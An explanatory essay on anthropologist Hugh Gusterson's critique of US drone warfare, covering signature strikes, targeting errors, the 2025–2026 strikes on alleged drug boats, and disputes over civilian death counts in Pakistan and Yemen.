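# Hugh Gusterson on drone warfare: signature strikes, civilian deaths and the claim of humane war

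## Gusterson's argument that precision does not make war humane

Hugh Gusterson is an anthropologist of militarism who studies the people who design weapons, the people who use them and the reasons governments give for using them. He began in the 1980s with fieldwork at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Humanities Futures' *Hugh Gusterson* (2016) lists *Nuclear Rites* and *People of the Bomb* among his earlier books. He taught at George Washington University when he wrote about drones, and Policy Options lists him as a professor at the University of British Columbia.

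Gusterson has set out his views on drones mainly in two texts, the short book *Drone* (MIT Press, 2016) and the article *Drone Warfare in Waziristan and the New Military Humanism* (*Current Anthropology*, 2019). In the book, he argues that a precise weapon does not by itself make a war humane, because orders, incentives and targeting rules determine who dies. He says the rules loosened during the American campaigns while officials kept describing the careful procedure they had started with.

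### The campaigns and the rules of war

In this debate, a drone is a remotely piloted aircraft like the Predator or Reaper. The Predator can stay up for about a day, film the ground from two miles up and fire two Hellfire missiles. Its pilot usually sits in a trailer in the United States, and about 170 people in several countries keep it flying.

Gusterson distinguishes between mixed and pure drone warfare. In mixed drone warfare, the United States used drones alongside ground troops and manned aircraft in recognised war zones. This was the case in Afghanistan and Iraq, where most of the strikes took place. Pure drone warfare took place in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the United States was not formally at war and had few or no troops on the ground. The CIA or the military's Joint Special Operations Command ran these strikes, which have drawn most of the controversy.

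Most of the drone strikes were in Pakistan, where there had been at least 375 by the time Gusterson finished the book in 2015. The CIA began striking there in June 2004, increased the pace in the last months of George W. Bush's presidency, and doubled it in 2010 under Barack Obama. Many of the missiles hit Waziristan, a poor and mostly Pashtun region on the Afghan border where Taliban fighters sheltered between battles. In Yemen, the first strike killed an al-Qaeda leader and five other people in November 2002. Strikes there resumed in 2011 and came about once a week in 2012. There had also been about a dozen strikes in Somalia since 2011.

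Two rules of war matter most for judging such attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim at military targets and tell fighters from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect is excessive for the military gain. A civilian death does not by itself break either rule. Gusterson gives the example of Matt Martin, a drone pilot who was following a man with a mortar through Sadr City, in Baghdad. Martin had clearance to fire but kept circling, hoping the man would drive back onto an open road. When fuel ran low, he chose an angle at which a brick wall would shield the neighbouring houses. Seconds before the missile hit, an old man walked into view. Gusterson regards the strike as lawful and the old man's death as nobody's fault.

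The same tradition also holds that if two weapons would destroy the same target, the attacker must choose the one that would kill fewer civilians. Much of the case for drones rests on this duty.

### The case for drones

Gusterson reports that Tom Malinowski, then of Human Rights Watch, surprised some of the audience at a 2011 conference by defending the drone as a more discriminating weapon than a manned aircraft. The pilot of a fast jet has little fuel and a few moments to judge what is below. A drone crew can watch for hours, send the video to several command centres at once, consult military lawyers and wait until bystanders leave.

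Peter Singer, a defence analyst (not the philosopher), compared this with the war over Kosovo in 1999. A NATO pilot who spotted a target had to put the plane on autopilot, write the coordinates on his lap with a grease pencil and radio them to base. Planners there tried to work out whether civilians were near the target, and a second aircraft usually made the attack. Errors could occur at every step, and the people on the ground could move in the meantime. A drone sends exact coordinates and live pictures, and Singer thought an AI simulation could also forecast how many civilians a strike would kill.

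The weapons have also become smaller. A Hellfire reportedly has a blast radius of fifteen to twenty metres. The Reaper can carry a smaller munition that is supposed to kill a person in one room without killing people in the next.

Obama and his officials built their public defence on these features. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser and later CIA director, said in 2012 that the government approved a strike on an individual only when it had "a high degree of confidence" about that person's identity. Obama said in a May 2013 speech that conventional bombs and missiles are less precise than drones, and that an invasion makes the United States an occupying army and kills large numbers of civilians. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought criticising drone technology made as little sense as criticising spears or catapults. He said the drone is so precise that, "if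 properly controlled, it could be more lawful" than the other weapons available.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser went further in his 2010 article *Moral Predators*, arguing for a duty to use drones. He holds that someone who orders another person to carry out a justified task should not expose that person to a risk of death that does nothing to help the task. A drone removes the danger to the pilot. So if a drone can do the job as well as a manned aircraft, and with as much care for civilians, a commander who sends a pilot anyway wrongs the pilot. On this view, opponents of drones must justify keeping a pilot in the cockpit.

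Strawser's argument applies only if the cause is just and the change of weapon does not make its users fight less justly. Koh's sentence also has a condition, "if properly controlled". Neither claimed that a drone strike is humane whatever the circumstances.

### Gusterson's reply

Gusterson accepts most of the technical claims about drones. He agrees that a drone can be more discriminating than a jet, and he thinks it would be perverse to ban armed drones while still allowing attacks on the same people with F-16s and artillery. But he objects to inferring what happens when a government uses drones from what the machines can do.

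Gusterson uses the term "drone essentialism" for the belief that a drone's technical features determine the consequences of its use. People make the same mistake when they assume that "nonlethal" weapons do not kill, although police officers have killed many people with them, or that nuclear weapons are genocidal by nature, although a state could fire one at a submarine or keep it only as a deterrent. He calls a drone a "socio-technical ensemble". How many civilians the same aircraft kills, with the same camera and missiles, depends on the crew's orders and training, pressure from commanders on the ground and the organisation's habits.

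His most detailed example is from Afghanistan in February 2010, where a Predator followed a convoy of villagers for four and a half hours. David Cloud of the *Los Angeles Times* reconstructed the episode from transcripts he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The crew in Nevada conferred throughout with a special forces team on the ground and video analysts in Florida. When the travellers knelt, the crew assumed they were praying and treated prayer as a sign that people were insurgents. When one driver flashed his headlights at another, the pilot of a second aircraft reported that they were signalling. An analyst saw a child, and the camera operator answered, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour." After the attack, the villagers counted twenty-three dead, including children aged three and four. The United States put the number at fifteen or sixteen and conceded that they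 were civilians.

Malinowski had praised long observation, live video and multiple viewers, and this crew had all three. Here the extra viewers mostly confirmed one another's mistake. The case shows that these features are not enough to prevent such mistakes, though a single case is no basis for estimating how often they happen.

A drone can hit the intended place accurately even when its operators don't know who is there. In April 2015 Obama announced that a CIA strike in Pakistan that January had hit a compound with six people inside, where the agency had believed there were four. The other two were hostages, an American and an Italian, whom hours of surveillance had not revealed. The attack came about twenty months after Obama had promised to strike only with near certainty that no civilian would be hurt.

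Beyond single errors, Gusterson describes what he calls ethical slippage, a widening gap between the official account of careful targeting and what the campaigns did. Officials kept speaking as though every strike hit a named person whose file they had examined, even as the target lists grew and the CIA adopted signature strikes, which hit unidentified people whose behaviour looks like that of insurgents.

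In Gusterson's reading, the official account also helped to conceal the change. Brennan and Obama may have known how far practice had moved and misled the public, or the formal procedure may have "acted like a fog" that kept them from seeing it. Gusterson does not decide between the two. The difference matters a good deal for blame but less for his main claim, since in either case anyone who heard the procedure described would have had a false idea of the strikes.

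He compares the United States with Britain to show that institutions make the difference. Britain also flew armed drones, but until late 2015 it fired them only in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, on the ground that strikes outside established war zones would violate international law. Then a British drone struck a target in Syria. The comparison is good evidence for the narrow point that a government's view of the law can keep it from using drones in a country they could easily reach, and that a government can change its mind without any change in its aircraft. It is not evidence that British strikes killed fewer civilians where they did take place.

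A serving American drone pilot, speaking under the name Steve Lerman in Milkman's podcast episode *Drone*, has objected to part of this scheme. Lerman says there is no such thing as a drone-only war, because every mission draws on intelligence, satellites, other aircraft and some kind of force on the ground. This is a fair objection to the label "pure drone warfare", but it does not change the legal difference between Afghanistan and Yemen. It also tends to support the idea of the ensemble, since Lerman too treats the aircraft as one part of a much larger organisation.

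### What this adds to Koh

Gusterson recognizes that he might seem to be arguing with nobody, since Koh had already said that everything depends on use. In the conclusion of *Drone*, he quotes Koh's remark about spears and catapults as a criticism of drone essentialism, and he agrees that policing the uses of drones makes more sense than banning them. He adds that this would mean undoing the damage Koh did to international law.

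Gusterson makes the factual claim that Koh's condition was not met, which needs evidence from outside the philosophy of technology. He also explains how a true conditional statement can mislead. In a speech or a press briefing, "Drones can spare civilians if we control them properly" turns into "drones spare civilians", and the technical facts about cameras and warheads make the second sentence sound proven. In time, he writes, the talk of discriminate killing becomes one of several "threadbare alibis".

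More radically, Gusterson doubts that people in a guerrilla war divide neatly into fighters and civilians, a distinction the law requires drone crews to make. A young man may plant bombs for a month because he needs the money or because a clan leader has told him to. A family may put up Taliban fighters because it fears them and because refusing a guest brings shame. A better camera cannot settle whether such people are fighters or civilians. If Gusterson is right, the phrase "properly controlled" has no firm meaning in a place like Waziristan. He acknowledges that the same doubt applies to critics of drones who count dead civilians with confidence, and he thinks both sides have misdescribed what they are arguing about.

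Gusterson does not always heed his own warning about essences. His chapter on the law ends by calling the drone "an inherently colonialist technology" because it is slow, easy to shoot down and dependent on satellites, so only a rich state can fly it, and only over countries with weak air defences. He also thinks drones make it more tempting for presidents to fight because no Americans are killed, an argument he shares with the political theorists John Kaag and Sarah Kreps. Both arguments use features of the machine to explain the consequences of its use.

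One can reconcile them with the rest by saying that the technology limits where a state can strike and makes striking easier, while orders and training determine who dies. But "inherently" is too strong a word for a writer who points out a few pages later that the same drone could be used to verify an arms control treaty.

### New military humanism

In his 2019 article, Gusterson attacks the outlook named in its title, new military humanism, which justifies war as humane, in this case because drones are said to spare civilians. The Elliott School of International Affairs' *Professor Hugh Gusterson Featured in Current Anthropology* (2019) describes the article as an attempt to analyse the contradiction between drone essentialism and ethical slippage, so the two ideas from the book remain central.

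Gusterson's title repeats the exact words of an earlier one, Noam Chomsky's *The New Military Humanism* (1999), a hostile account of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Defenders of the Kosovo war called it humane because its purpose was to rescue a persecuted population, whereas defenders of drone strikes mostly point to the method and to how few bystanders die.

Other writers have described something similar. Vaheed Ramazani, in *Killer Drones, Legal Ethics, and the Inconvenient Referent*, calls the Obama administration's reasoning "lesser-evil humanitarianism" and argues that it made targeted killing look normal. *Drone horrors*, in Pakistan's Daily Times, used the term "drone essentialism" after a strike in South Waziristan that killed two children. It gave the term a slightly different meaning, the conviction that people who use drones do so in a way that keeps suffering low.

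Gusterson later told Milkman that the promise of precision appealed to Obama's "cool intellect" and to his idea of being "sort of a humanitarian warrior". He also said, in an account he had left out of the book, that Obama had at times tried to rein in the riskier strikes, including ones that were killing children. Obama only partly succeeded, Gusterson said, because the machinery was by then so deeply embedded in the CIA and the Pentagon. If so, some of the slippage went against the president's wishes.

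### Two killings, and the kind of evidence they are

Gusterson opens the book with two deaths, a pairing typical of how he works. On 5 August 2009 CIA officials in Virginia watched Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, lying on a roof in South Waziristan, in a picture sharp enough to show his intravenous drip. Two Hellfire missiles left only his torso and killed eleven other people: his wife, her parents, a lieutenant and seven bodyguards. The account comes from the *New Yorker*, which relied in part on a Pakistani minister who had seen the recording.

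The other death is Momina Bibi's. She was sixty-seven. Her son and two of her grandchildren described the strike, which happened the day before Eid, at a thinly attended congressional hearing where the interpreter wept. The children had been picking okra in the fields with her. They remembered the ground shaking, black smoke and a scream, then a second round of missiles a few minutes later. News outlets variously reported that three, four or five militants had died. Her son said his mother was the only person killed.

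Gusterson compares how the two accounts are told. The first describes only what could be seen, ends soon after the explosion and treats only one of the twelve deaths as important. The second includes sound, smell and pain, and continues into the family's grief. An official who knows drone war only from the first kind of account will find it easy to think of it as clean. The strike that killed Mehsud also killed his wife and her parents, even though it fit the official description about as well as any strike could, with a known enemy, a clear picture and hours to decide.

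The two cases prove little about drone strikes in general, because Gusterson chose them for their contrast and they don't show how many strikes resembled either one. The geographer Derek Gregory chose the same pair, and his *Dirty dancing* (Gregory, 2016) opens with Mehsud on the roof. *POV in the killbox*, a post on Gregory's site Geographical Imaginations, notes that the two writers use the comparison to different effect. Gregory is interested in how the tribal areas became a place where ordinary legal protection did not apply.

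In most of *Drone*, Gusterson interprets pilots' memoirs, victims' testimony, official speeches, human rights reports and a great deal of journalism. One of the few things he saw for himself was a protest by about thirty people outside the Smithsonian's air and space museum in Washington. He told Milkman that MIT Press wanted a short book that would frame the debate early, without much "thick description", the close first-hand observation that anthropologists usually prize, which partly explains why he included so little of his own. The book is therefore strongest on how people talk about drones. Its account of the targeting rules and of whom drones killed can be no better than the leaks and counts that other people gathered.

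He also says at the outset that he does not mean to make a case for or against drones. He stays neutral on the aircraft itself but criticises American policy. He accuses the Obama administration of "legalistic opportunism" and of picking from the law "as if it were a buffet dinner", and he wants an end to targeted killing outside recognised war zones. In an interview with Drew Zackary, he said he had deliberately put his most polemical chapter last, so that readers who liked drones would by then have some reason to trust him. In the same interview, he called strikes on rescuers a war crime, said he would defend some other uses of drones, and again rejected a ban.

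Gusterson discusses weapons that choose their own targets most fully in a speculative passage at the end of *Drone*. He imagines the CIA flying insect-sized drones that recognise faces and kill. At first a person in Virginia approves every match. Then a bomber gets away because the contractor on duty was distracted by a video game, and the agency takes the human out of the decision. He also imagines a better future, in which a treaty requires that a human make each decision to kill and that the video be kept for an international court. Gusterson thinks the bad future is more likely because he expects rules to loosen as they did in Pakistan, though he notes that the rules there eventually tightened again.

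## How signature strikes choose their targets

The CIA has never published its rules for choosing targets in Pakistan, and for years the government would not discuss the strikes. The agency's censors made Leon Panetta, a former director, leave drone strikes out of his memoir. Embassy staff nicknamed drones "Voldemorts", after the Harry Potter villain whose name people avoid. Outsiders therefore rely on leaked documents, news reporting, and remarks by officials, many of them anonymous, to learn how targets are chosen.

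Sources like these can establish that a practice existed. Some officials criticized signature strikes and others defended them, but both groups described much the same thing, so there is little reason to doubt that the strikes took place. A leaked order can also show the wording of a rule. It is much harder to find out how often crews followed the rule, because people leak what alarms them or flatters their agency, and outsiders can't examine the cases they leave out. Gusterson relies on leaks when he writes that most drone strikes were signature strikes. He may be right, but no public record sorts the strikes by type.

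### Names and behaviour

A personality strike targets a named person. Military and intelligence agencies kept separate but overlapping lists of people they wanted to kill, and committees from several agencies took nominations to the White House. Each candidate reportedly had a "baseball card" with a picture and a short biography. According to the journalist Jeremy Scahill, it took just under sixty days to build a file and get it approved, and the permission to attack expired after another sixty. Scahill claims that as the deadline approached, officials were more tempted to accept weak confirmation of the target's identity or a high risk to civilians.

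Not everyone on a list had attacked Americans. The CIA's first drone strike in Pakistan killed Nek Muhammad, a tribal leader whom American officials regarded as mainly a problem for Pakistan. The *New York Times* later reported that the agency had agreed to kill him in return for access to Pakistani airspace.

Signature strikes target people who behave the way the CIA expects insurgents to behave. Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, proposed them in 2008, when growing numbers of Taliban fighters were crossing from Pakistan into Afghanistan and the Pakistani army was not stopping them. After President Bush approved, crews no longer had to know who their targets were, and the number of strikes rose steeply. Some intelligence officials called signature strikes "crowd killing".

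The full list of signatures is still secret, but some examples have become public. CIA targeters reportedly believed that Pashtun men urinate standing up, while Arab men, who were more likely to belong to al-Qaeda, squat. Men of military age ran the greatest risk. The journalist Jonathan Landay pointed out that militants and ordinary tribesmen in the tribal areas dress alike, and that Pashtun men have carried weapons for centuries.

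In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too loose. They complained that when the agency sees "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thinks it has found a training camp. Men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be making a bomb, or they could be farmers. E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, a chapter on targeting with phone data, describes the jumping jacks line as a joke. It shows that some people inside the government distrusted the criteria, but it isn't evidence that the CIA killed anyone for exercising.

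Counterterrorism officials told the same newspaper that the method was simple logic, because people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of a top al-Qaeda operative, are "probably up to no good". Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations compared this reasoning with Obama's remarks about Trayvon Martin, a black teenager whom a neighbourhood-watch volunteer shot dead in Florida. Zenko wrote that Obama objected to treating people as dangerous because of their appearance or associations, yet his signature strikes depended on the same kind of profiling.

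Soldiers mostly kill strangers, and the rules of war allow this when the strangers' conduct shows that they are fighters. Matt Martin followed a man with a mortar through Sadr City and knew him only as "Rocket Man". Gusterson discusses him under personality strikes, but the mortar identified him as a fighter. The objection to signature strikes must therefore be that the signs are too weak, not that the targets are anonymous. According to E-International Relations, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains. The United States has not ratified that protocol, though it accepts the duty of distinction.

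### Why common behaviour is a weak sign

A test that seems accurate can still pick out mostly the wrong people. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 men in a hypothetical district are insurgents, and that a behavioural test flags 90 per cent of the insurgents but only 5 per cent of the other men. The test would flag 180 insurgents and 490 other men, so only about 27 per cent of the 670 men flagged would be insurgents.

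The test flags so many innocent men because they far outnumber the insurgents. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were insurgents, the same test would flag 1,800 of them and 400 others, so about 82 per cent of the flagged men would be insurgents. Part of the officials' defence is therefore sensible, since analysts who watch only places where insurgents gather, or only the companions of a known commander, raise the share of insurgents among the people they are looking at. But the government has published no figures that would show whether they raise it far enough. One Pakistani also told the journalist Steve Coll that people have no choice but to shelter the Taliban, and where that is true, the company a man keeps is poor evidence that he is an insurgent.

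The same arithmetic applies to phone records. Edward Snowden leaked slides about SKYNET, a programme the National Security Agency (NSA) used to search Pakistani phone data for people who travelled, swapped handsets or switched off their phones as terrorist suspects did. It gave the highest score to Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Pakistan, who met militants to interview them. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified at war crimes tribunals, criticised the method because the NSA had very few known terrorists with which to train and test it. If the NSA tested the programme on the same people it had trained it on, the results would look much too good. Even a false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent would wrongly flag about 15,000 people in a country the size of Pakistan.

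According to E-International Relations, nobody outside the government knows whether SKYNET ever led to a strike. But Hayden said in 2014 that the United States kills people based on metadata, the record of who called whom, when and from where. His remark makes it likely that some analysis of this kind informed targeting, but it does not show which programme was used or how much weight the analysis carried.

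Reuters reported in 2010 that, of about 500 people the CIA believed it had killed with drones in the previous two years, 14 were top-tier militants and 25 were mid- to high-level organisers. That leaves about 460 others, or roughly twelve for each top-tier militant or organiser. John Kerry, as secretary of state, nevertheless said that drones hit only "confirmed terrorist targets at the highest level".

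The figures are hard to reconcile with Kerry's description, but they do not measure how common signature strikes were. A personality strike can also kill minor figures, as when the missiles that killed Baitullah Mehsud killed a lieutenant and seven bodyguards. Killing a foot soldier in a war is not in itself unlawful. The total also depends on who the CIA believed it had killed, so if analysts mistook farmers for fighters, the farmers are probably among the 461.

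### Gatherings and rescuers

On 17 March 2011 missiles killed about forty people at a jirga, an assembly of elders, in Datta Khel, North Waziristan. The men had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Pakistan's army chief publicly condemned the attack, while unnamed American officials insisted that the dead were militants. Writers on drones usually treat it as a signature strike, though the US government has never explained how it chose the target. A few Taliban were reportedly present. If so, the crew may have correctly identified some of the men as militants but been wrong to infer that the others were too.

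A drone also struck a smaller meeting in Yemen. In August 2012 an imam called Salem preached against al-Qaeda in the village of Khashamir. Three young men then came to the village and demanded to see him. He agreed to meet them in the open, outside the mosque, and brought his relative Waleed, a policeman, for protection. The drone killed all five. E-International Relations infers, without any official account, that this was probably a signature strike. Salem's brother-in-law, Faisal bin Ali Jaber, asked why nobody had arrested the three men at a checkpoint less than a kilometre away, or fired on them while they were still alone.

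In December 2013 a strike in Yemen hit several cars in a wedding convoy. Gregory Johnsen, an expert on the country, blames faulty intelligence and notes that the United States continued to call it a clean strike that had killed only terrorists. In *Killer Drones, Legal Ethics, and the Inconvenient Referent*, Ramazani lists the relabelling of a wedding procession as a military convoy as one way to shift people from one legal category to another. But Johnsen says the missiles missed an intended target, so this may have been a personality strike that hit the wrong cars.

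Gusterson classes double-tap strikes as a kind of signature strike, because they depend on the assumption that anyone who helps the victims must be working with them. Some drones also attacked the funerals of people killed earlier. One humanitarian organisation told its workers to stay away from a strike site for six hours, and many people in the tribal areas stopped going to funerals. In an online discussion, a drone operator asked colleagues how many of them had killed a group of people, "watched the funeral, then killed them too".

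Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected that people who pull bodies from rubble may be bystanders acting on a humane instinct. Clive Stafford Smith, who headed the legal charity Reprieve, compared striking rescuers to attacking the Red Cross on a battlefield. A report by the Stanford and New York University law schools concluded that intentional strikes on first responders may be war crimes.

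The case against a second strike that kills rescuers depends largely on whether the crew meant to hit them. Digging out a wounded fighter does not make a rescuer a fighter, so a crew that aims at rescuers has very little defence. A crew that fires again at a surviving commander would have to count the rescuers as expected civilian deaths and ask whether the attack was still proportionate. Villagers can testify that a second missile came, but they seldom know what its crew was aiming at. Gregory calls the second strike at Momina Bibi's home a double tap, and the CIA has never said what that strike was for.

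### Mistakes about named people

Knowing a target's name helps only if somebody can connect it with the person on the screen. Drone cameras are not sharp enough to match a face with a photograph, and the United States had few reliable agents near insurgent leaders in Waziristan or Yemen, so it relied heavily on tracking phones. The NSA team with the informal motto "We Track 'Em, You Whack 'Em" located the phones.

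*Der Spiegel* reported that if a suspect in Afghanistan gave his name even once in a monitored call, the military treated voice recognition as positive identification and as grounds for an airstrike for the next twenty-four hours. A former drone operator told Scahill and Glenn Greenwald that some targets had as many as sixteen SIM cards, while others lent their phones to friends, wives and children. "We're not going after people", the operator said. "We're going after their phones." Another insider told Scahill that analysts sometimes discovered, months or years later, that they had been following the target's mother.

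The case of Zabet Amanullah shows how such a mistake can persist despite a great deal of contrary evidence. Amanullah was an Afghan politician who had fought the Soviets and refused to join the Taliban. American databases listed his SIM card as belonging to Mohammed Amin, a senior Taliban figure, perhaps because of a malicious informant or an error made when the two men once spoke by phone. Amanullah used his own name in his calls, campaigned in an election, gave radio interviews and telephoned district police chiefs every day to report his movements. Analysts decided that "Zabet Amanullah" was an alias of Amin's, and the military killed Amanullah from the air during a campaign rally. Gusterson writes of a list of people "to be killed in signature strikes", which must be a slip, since the military attacked Amanullah because it believed he was one particular man on that list.

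The CIA made a similar mistake at a funeral in North Waziristan. It was looking for Badruddin Haqqani, second in command of the Haqqani network, an insurgent group allied with the Taliban. Operators picked out a man the mourners greeted with unusual deference, and a missile destroyed his car when he left. The man was Badruddin's younger brother Mohammad, a religious student who, according to friends, had nothing to do with terrorism. The operators had a named target, but they picked the man out by his behaviour, as in a signature strike.

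Informants could also mislead. The United States was widely rumoured to pay people to mark homes and cars with tracking devices, and a former State Department official said the bounties were as high as $5,000, several years' income in Waziristan. The anthropologist Akbar Ahmed thought tribesmen were using the strikes to settle scores.

Reprieve tried to measure the problem from press reports. It found forty-one men who had been reported killed in more than one strike, on average more than three times each. Reprieve asked who had died in the earlier strikes if those reports were wrong. The study cannot distinguish missiles that hit the wrong person from news stories that attached a famous name to a strike aimed at somebody else, but in either case the public had heard a confident, false identification.

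German analysts in the NATO force in Afghanistan were stricter, refusing to pass on targeting information unless they could confirm in real time who was holding a phone. Far fewer targeted killings took place in the areas where they were responsible. Their refusals probably explain some of the difference, but the comparison doesn't adjust for how much fighting there was in each region.

### Strikes on alleged drug boats

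The Germans also objected in secret when the American general Bantz John Craddock, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered strikes on Afghan drug traffickers even if no one had shown they were connected to the Taliban. Officials in Berlin said this broke the laws of war.

In September 2025 the United States began killing suspected traffickers at sea, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. By 1 December 2026 the strikes had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). The Associated Press counted at least 248 deaths, even after another strike on 5 December, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026).

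News reports have repeatedly compared these attacks to signature strikes. *'Enemy KIA'*, a November 2025 CNN report by Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, described a briefing at which Pentagon officials spoke to lawmakers of a "target signature". Most of the strikes up to then had used drones built to carry Hellfire missiles, though gunships had also taken part. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told CNN that a boat with certain characteristics may simply be presumed to carry drugs, but added that the government might have better information it did not want to reveal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as promising to treat smugglers "EXACTLY how we treated Al-Qaeda", and reported that the targeting criteria borrowed language from the campaign against the group.

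The government denies that the boat strikes are signature strikes. Representative Sara Jacobs said officials had told her that the attacks did not count as signature strikes because they were "not just about pattern of life". The same officials admitted that they did not know everyone on the boats. The officials argued that the target was the narcotics and not the people, according to torre.news' *Trump’s ‘drug boat’ attacks mirror controversial Obama-era tactic* (2025), which summarised a *New York Times* article. Hegseth has said that intelligence knew every boat was smuggling drugs, as OPB's *US carries out new strike in Caribbean, killing 3 alleged drug smugglers* (2025) reported. A spokesman for Southern Command, which runs the operation, told The Intercept (2026) that every target meets the criteria set by the Justice Department's lawyers.

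Those criteria do not fit the answer about narcotics very well. In *Killing Spree*, a report for the advocacy group WOLA, Isacson and Walsh (2026) cite an order that requires only "reasonable certainty" that the adult men aboard belong to or are affiliated with a listed group. Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that the briefers said they did not need to identify anyone. In June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine disclosed that evidence of drugs on the boat was not among the military's three criteria, although an earlier *Washington Post* report had listed it as one of the factors. If Kaine is right, the military can attack a boat without evidence of the drugs it says it is targeting, and without knowing who is aboard. The comparison with signature strikes is therefore fair with regard to identification, even if the signs include intercepted messages as well as a boat's movements.

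The Coast Guard's record gives some idea of how reliable such intelligence is. Over thirteen months in 2024 and 2025, one in five vessels it stopped on suspicion of smuggling had no contraband on board. Some crews may have thrown their cargo into the sea, and the military may hold its lethal strikes to a higher standard. Still, when the Coast Guard boards a vessel and finds nothing, it can let the crew go, which is not possible after a lethal strike.

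Lawyers have mostly argued about whether there is a war at all. Human Rights Watch (2025) holds that human rights law governs the strikes and that they are extrajudicial killings. An analysis at Just Security also finds no armed conflict. If there is none, a smuggler is not a lawful military target, even if the intelligence about him is perfect.

In the campaign's first attack, on 2 September 2025, the commander also ordered a second strike, which killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. Mascaro of the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had known there were survivors. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* argues that the justification for killing them would fail even if the United States were at war with the cartels. Officials considered one of the eleven people who had been aboard a member of a listed group and the other ten "affiliates".

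## Counting the civilian dead

How officials label a dead man also determines whether he appears in the civilian toll. For years the United States published no toll for Pakistan, so three organisations compiled their own. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London group critical of drone strikes, produced the highest estimates. The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank more favourable to the strikes, produced lower ones. The Long War Journal, which has strong ties to the American military and is funded by the neoconservative Foundation for the Defense of Democracies, produced the lowest.

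### How a strike becomes a number

Most entries in these databases come from reporters who have not seen the site. In *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, Grut and Shah (2012) reviewed the press reports behind every recorded strike in Pakistan in 2011 and found that a few local stringers supply the same material to several wire agencies and newspapers. The stringers often cannot reach the site, so they rely on a handful of anonymous Pakistani officials, probably army officers. The story usually gives a location, a target such as a car or a compound, the number of dead and the officials' claim that the dead were militants. The tracking groups add up the reported deaths, and other journalists quote the totals as if someone had counted the bodies.

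This process favours the officials' version. If one stringer finds evidence of civilian deaths and three or four others do not, international outlets usually leave that evidence out. Press reports for 2011 described 330 to 575 of the dead as militants, but Grut and Shah could find no source except anonymous officials for 100 to 219 of them.

Gusterson takes his list of obstacles to counting the dead in Waziristan largely from a report by the Stanford and New York University law schools. Army checkpoints can make a trip of a few hours take days, or prevent people from completing it. Residents fear that the army or the Taliban will kill them for talking to outsiders. A missile may leave so little of its victims that neighbours cannot say how many there were. One witness thought four people had died but said it could have been five or six. Purdah, the seclusion of women from men outside the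 family, means that a man may not know which women died in the next compound, or even in his own extended family's compound. Insurgents wear no uniform, so nobody can tell from a man's body whether he was an insurgent or a civilian.

Insurgents also distort the record. They have tweeted pictures of dead children while recruiting teenagers to fight. According to The New Republic's *Civilian Casualties of Drone Strikes*, al-Qaeda and the Taliban have exploited civilian totals that were presumably exaggerated, and have denied that their commanders were dead. Militants may also move the bodies soon after a strike. Propaganda raises the civilian count, while hidden women and the officials' habits lower it, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

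### What to do with an unidentified man

The three trackers read many of the same articles but still disagree, mainly because they follow different rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US drone strikes in Pakistan*, a public spreadsheet, lists a strike only if at least two credible sources reported it. The Bureau takes the lowest figure from any source as its minimum and the highest as its maximum, adjusts the range when sources clearly revise their figures, and keeps every record open. One entry, preserved in Airwars' *The Bush Years*, concerns an attack on 5 November 2005 that missed an al-Qaeda leader, destroyed his house and killed eight people, including his wife. The Bureau had to reconcile accounts from unnamed villagers, unnamed army officials and a named witness, and recorded three to eight civilian deaths.

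New America counts a civilian death only if more than one news outlet reported it. Since August 2012 it has also had an "unknown" category for cases where the reports conflict. Grut and Shah object that the rule tends to exclude relatives' accounts, because several outlets will carry the same official's statement while perhaps only one will have interviewed a relative.

The Long War Journal publishes a single figure. Its managing editor, Bill Roggio, told Grut and Shah that he uses whichever report he finds most reliable, and that civilian deaths are not his main subject. Gusterson says the Journal relies heavily on unnamed American intelligence officials and assumes the dead were militants unless someone clearly proves otherwise. In *Pakistan Strikes*, Roggio describes the totals as estimates, because the Taliban control the areas struck and few reporters work there.

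The estimated share of civilians among the dead can depend heavily on how people of unknown status are classified. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA’s Predator Drone Campaign* covered 1,372 deaths up to June 2010 and classed 68 as civilians, 1,098 as suspected militants and 206 as unknown. Civilians made up 5 per cent of the dead if all the unknown people were militants, and 20 per cent if they were all civilians.

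Grut and Shah recounted deaths from drone strikes in 2011 using the trackers' own listed sources and found reports of 72 to 155 civilian deaths. The Bureau's strike entries gave a similar total of 68 to 157. The Long War Journal reported 30, and New America reported only 3 to 9, with another 32 to 66 dead listed as unknown. On New America's minimum figures, civilians made up less than 1 per cent of that year's dead, or almost 10 per cent if the unknown are counted as civilians.

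Much of the gap comes from the strike on the jirga at Datta Khel. New America classed people who died there as "unknown", while Grut and Shah thought there was strong evidence that 24 of them were civilians. Grut and Shah stress that their recount measures only what the press reported. But 52 of the civilians they counted were identified by name, which is better evidence than an anonymous official's description.

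The trackers can also miss whole strikes. A strike in October 2011 killed at least thirteen people, and news of it came out two days later, when the injured reached a hospital. New America added the strike only after Grut and Shah sent their findings.

### The totals for Pakistan and Yemen

Gusterson's book gives the figures as of about 2015. The last two columns below pair the low civilian figure with the low total and the high civilian figure with the high total.

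| Count | Killed | Civilians | Share in the book | Low with low | High with high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 2,438–3,942 | 416–959 | 10–40% | 17% | 24% |
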